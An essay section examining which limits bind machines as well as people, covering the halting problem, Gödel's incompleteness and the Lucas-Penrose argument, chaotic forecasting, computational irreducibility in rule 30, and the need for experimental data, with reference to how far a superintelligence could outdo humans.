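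## Which limits bind machines as well as people?

Machines can exceed a limit only if it comes from the way people are built. People can keep about four items in mind at once and live for about eighty years, but a machine need not share either limit. Other limits come from logic, physics or a lack of information, and they apply to any reasoner. A question that nothing could ever answer is therefore not evidence against the central argument, because it limits people and machines alike.

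### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is false. So a method that could tell whether any given program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other questions. Turing's work in 1936 implies that no such method exists.

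Turing explained the proof to the computer scientist Christopher Strachey in a railway carriage in 1953, and Strachey promptly forgot it. Strachey (1965) later published a version only a few lines long. Suppose a program T could examine any program and correctly report whether it stops. We could then write a program P with these instructions:

1. Use T to find out whether P stops.
2. If the result is "yes", loop for ever.
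3. If the result is "no", stop.

If T's result is "yes", P never stops, and if it is "no", P stops. T is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The same goes for a person who follows a fixed procedure, since a program could follow it too. But the proof rules out only a single method that works for every program. People and machines can still settle particular cases, and one may be much better at it than the other.

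### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

In 1931 Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms and rules can prove every truth of arithmetic if the system contains enough arithmetic and a computer could list its theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The halting problem gives a short proof that no consistent system can prove every truth about which programs run for ever. Suppose one could. We could then run any program while searching the system's theorems for a proof that it never stops. Eventually we would either see the program stop or find the proof. We could trust the proof, because if the program did stop, the system could prove that too, by following the program's steps, and would contradict itself. We would then have a method for deciding whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

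Gödel's second theorem says that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* gives the example of a Turing machine that stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZF can't prove that it does. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia described a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZF can't settle. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records that by 21 October 2026 people had reduced this to 215 states, with help from ChatGPT and Claude. AI has helped to show where the limit lies, but that doesn't let anyone get past it.

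A reasoner can always move to stronger axioms. Second-order arithmetic proves that first-order arithmetic is consistent, and third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order, but none of them proves its own consistency. A machine that added axioms by a fixed rule would still amount to a single system, with some truths it couldn't prove. Those unprovable truths can differ from one system to another, so one reasoner might be able to prove something that another can't.

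### Does incompleteness show that people surpass machines?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first theorem proves that minds aren't machines. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine can prove exactly the mathematics that people can. The machine corresponds to a formal system, and Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in the system." If the system is consistent, the sentence has no proof, so it is true. The machine can't prove it, but Lucas thought people could see that it was true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only creates a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence.

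The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and later argued that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. If Lucas and Penrose were right, people could exceed a limit that computers couldn't.

The standard reply is that the Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent. The machine can itself prove that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. To do better than the machine, people would have to know that the system is consistent. If the system matched everything people can prove, that would mean knowing that their own reasoning is consistent, and Lucas hasn't shown that they know this.

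Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a system is consistent. The usual axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis are consistent only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was until the proof of November 2026. Lucas's argument requires that people can, at least in principle, judge whether any such system is consistent, but he can't just assume that they have an ability no machine could have.

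Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. He argued that people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. But a machine could also withdraw claims when it found a contradiction. And correcting the contradictions we notice doesn't show that none are left. The logician Gottlob Frege worked for years on axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

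Another objection uses C. H. Whiteley's 1962 sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. So people may have blind spots much like the ones Lucas found in machines. Many logicians and philosophers reject Lucas's argument, including, according to Raatikainen, Gödel and Turing.

### Gödel's either-or

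In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both. He reasoned that if some machine could prove exactly what people can in principle prove, then people could not prove the truths it missed either.

Koellner sets out precise assumptions under which the either-or follows. The logician William Reinhardt proved that these assumptions are compatible with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that they are even compatible with the mind *knowing* that it is a machine, although it can't know which one. So Lucas's conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions.

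Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question. These beliefs, if true, would support the central argument in mathematics, but he never claimed to have proved them.

Suppose instead that people are equivalent to some machine and can't prove a certain truth. Another machine might have that truth as an axiom and prove it in one line. People could understand the statement and follow the proof, but they couldn't prove the axiom itself. The machine would know more than people only if it had a good reason to accept the axiom, rather than just having it built in.

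All this concerns an idealised mind with unlimited time that never makes a lasting mistake. In *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, Feferman says he thinks it is hubris to try to establish by mathematics alone what mathematicians can do. Avron (2020) lists six writers who have criticised the either-or, including Koellner, who doubts the terms of the whole debate. So incompleteness gives us, at most, a reason to think that any machine will miss some truths, and no reason to think that people will find them.

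### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 4 °C. If today's measurement is wrong by e, the error after t days is e × 2ᵗ.

| Error in today's measurement | Days until the error reaches 4 °C |
|---|---|
| 0.004 °C | 10 |
| 0.000004 °C | 20 |
| 0.000000004 °C | 30 |

If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a weather forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. A forecast for 100 days ahead would need a measurement accurate to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ °C. No amount of intelligence would make this possible, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the state of the atmosphere.

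Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on local climate history. A superintelligence might extend that limit by some days with better instruments and models. It could also predict averages, as people do when they say that July will be warmer than January, and it might find patterns that people have missed.

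Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects what people do. A manipulator may not need precise predictions, since advertisers do well without knowing what any particular customer will do next.

### Processes with no shortcut

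A process can be hard to predict even when there is no measurement error. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through its steps.

His favourite example, rule 30, starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. Each new row depends on the one above. A new cell is black if exactly one of these is true:

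- The cell above and to the left is black.
- At least one of the other two cells, directly above or above and to the right, is black.

The middle column of Rule 30 begins black, black, white, black, black, and looks random as it continues. In the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prize money to anyone who could settle whether there is a fast way to find the nth cell. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell.

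Some other patterns do have a shortcut. Wolfram describes one in which cell n of the middle column is black or white depending on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary. In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000, which has seven 1s, so we can find the colour of cell 1,000,000 in a few seconds.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility will always prevent AI from completely solving science. He thinks that nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, so no predictor can systematically find their outcomes in fewer steps than the processes themselves take. He trained a small neural network on 32 million examples of a similar pattern, and it predicted the simple parts well but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong. This is weak evidence for his argument, because a better network,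 or one that reasoned about the rule, might have predicted more.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines computational irreducibility and proves that nothing can predict an irreducible process faster than a simulation could. But proving that a particular process is irreducible is hard. Nobody has done so for the cellular automaton rule 30, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) still gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a given cell in its middle column. Complexity theorists have at least proved that some problems have no large shortcut. For example, some problems that a computer can solve in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, cannot be solved in about n².

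Even if rule 30 has no shortcut, machines can get further with it than people can. Reaching cell number 1,000,000 takes a trillion updates, which a computer doing a billion updates a second would finish in 17 minutes. It would take a person as long to do them by hand as to do the arithmetic behind one word from a language model. So a machine can go beyond human limits in the third sense while still being bound by the limit it shares with people.

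### Questions that need an experiment

Some questions are impossible to answer without new data. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, for reasons that existing data does not reveal. No amount of thinking will uncover the risk, and a trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

A better reasoner can often find an answer with fewer experiments, but there is a minimum. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 tests. Mixing drops from half the samples and testing the mixture shows which half the virus is in, and repeating this finds the sample in ten tests. Even a superintelligence couldn't be sure of finding it in nine yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of results.

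People who expect a lot from superintelligence think that existing data support many more conclusions than anyone has drawn. For example, astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference in 1915, but a better physicist might have done so sooner. Some optimists add that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. In their view, once we have the laws, experiments mainly save us computation, because we could in principle calculate the results.

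Sceptics reply that the laws don't tell us how the world started or what has happened in it since. Nobody could infer from quantum theory alone that dogs exist or which diseases they get. Calculating how a body works from the behaviour of its atoms would also require an infeasible amount of computation, and chaos would limit its accuracy. And some experiments are slow whoever designs them. It takes forty years to find out directly whether a treatment at 40 prevents dementia at 80.

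Many optimists accept that a superintelligence would still need some new data, and claim only that it would need much less than people do. This seems right, though how much less probably varies a lot between fields. In mathematics, a machine needs no experiments. In medicine, it might find an early sign of dementia that would make a forty-year trial unnecessary, but it would need data from patients to know whether the sign was reliable.

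### How close are people to these limits?

Machines may still be able to get far ahead of people within these limits, because a limit can apply to both and be a long way off. Nothing can travel faster than light, but light is about 30 million times faster than the best sprinter, so cars and rockets can be much faster than people. Heninger and Johnson, who stress the limits that chaos imposes, still think there are undoubtedly many tasks on which a superintelligence could do far better than people. On some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, people are already close to the limit, so we have to check each task separately.

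Nobody knows how close people are to some limits, such as what the ZF axioms of set theory can prove about Turing machines. People have worked out which machines with up to five states eventually stop, if the machines use two symbols and start with a blank tape. BusyBeaverWiki puts the smallest size at which ZF can't settle every case between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

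The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, but in *Superintelligence*, a post on his website, he says it is far from certain that AI could be wildly smarter. One of his reasons is that many computational problems seem to become exponentially harder as they grow. He may be right, but nobody has proved that the problems he means, the NP-hard ones, can't be solved efficiently. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption, is also unproven.

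Mathematicians have wrongly ruled out a shortcut before. Until the 1990s they assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without first computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it, at least for π in binary. The work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position, so his method saves less work than it might seem to.

The limits that Turing and Gödel found are much more secure, because they have been proved. The proofs apply to reasoners that a Turing machine could imitate, which include all of today's AI systems. The limit on forecasting chaotic systems depends on well-tested physics. But the only reason to think that rule 30 has no shortcut is that nobody has found one, and a machine might find one.
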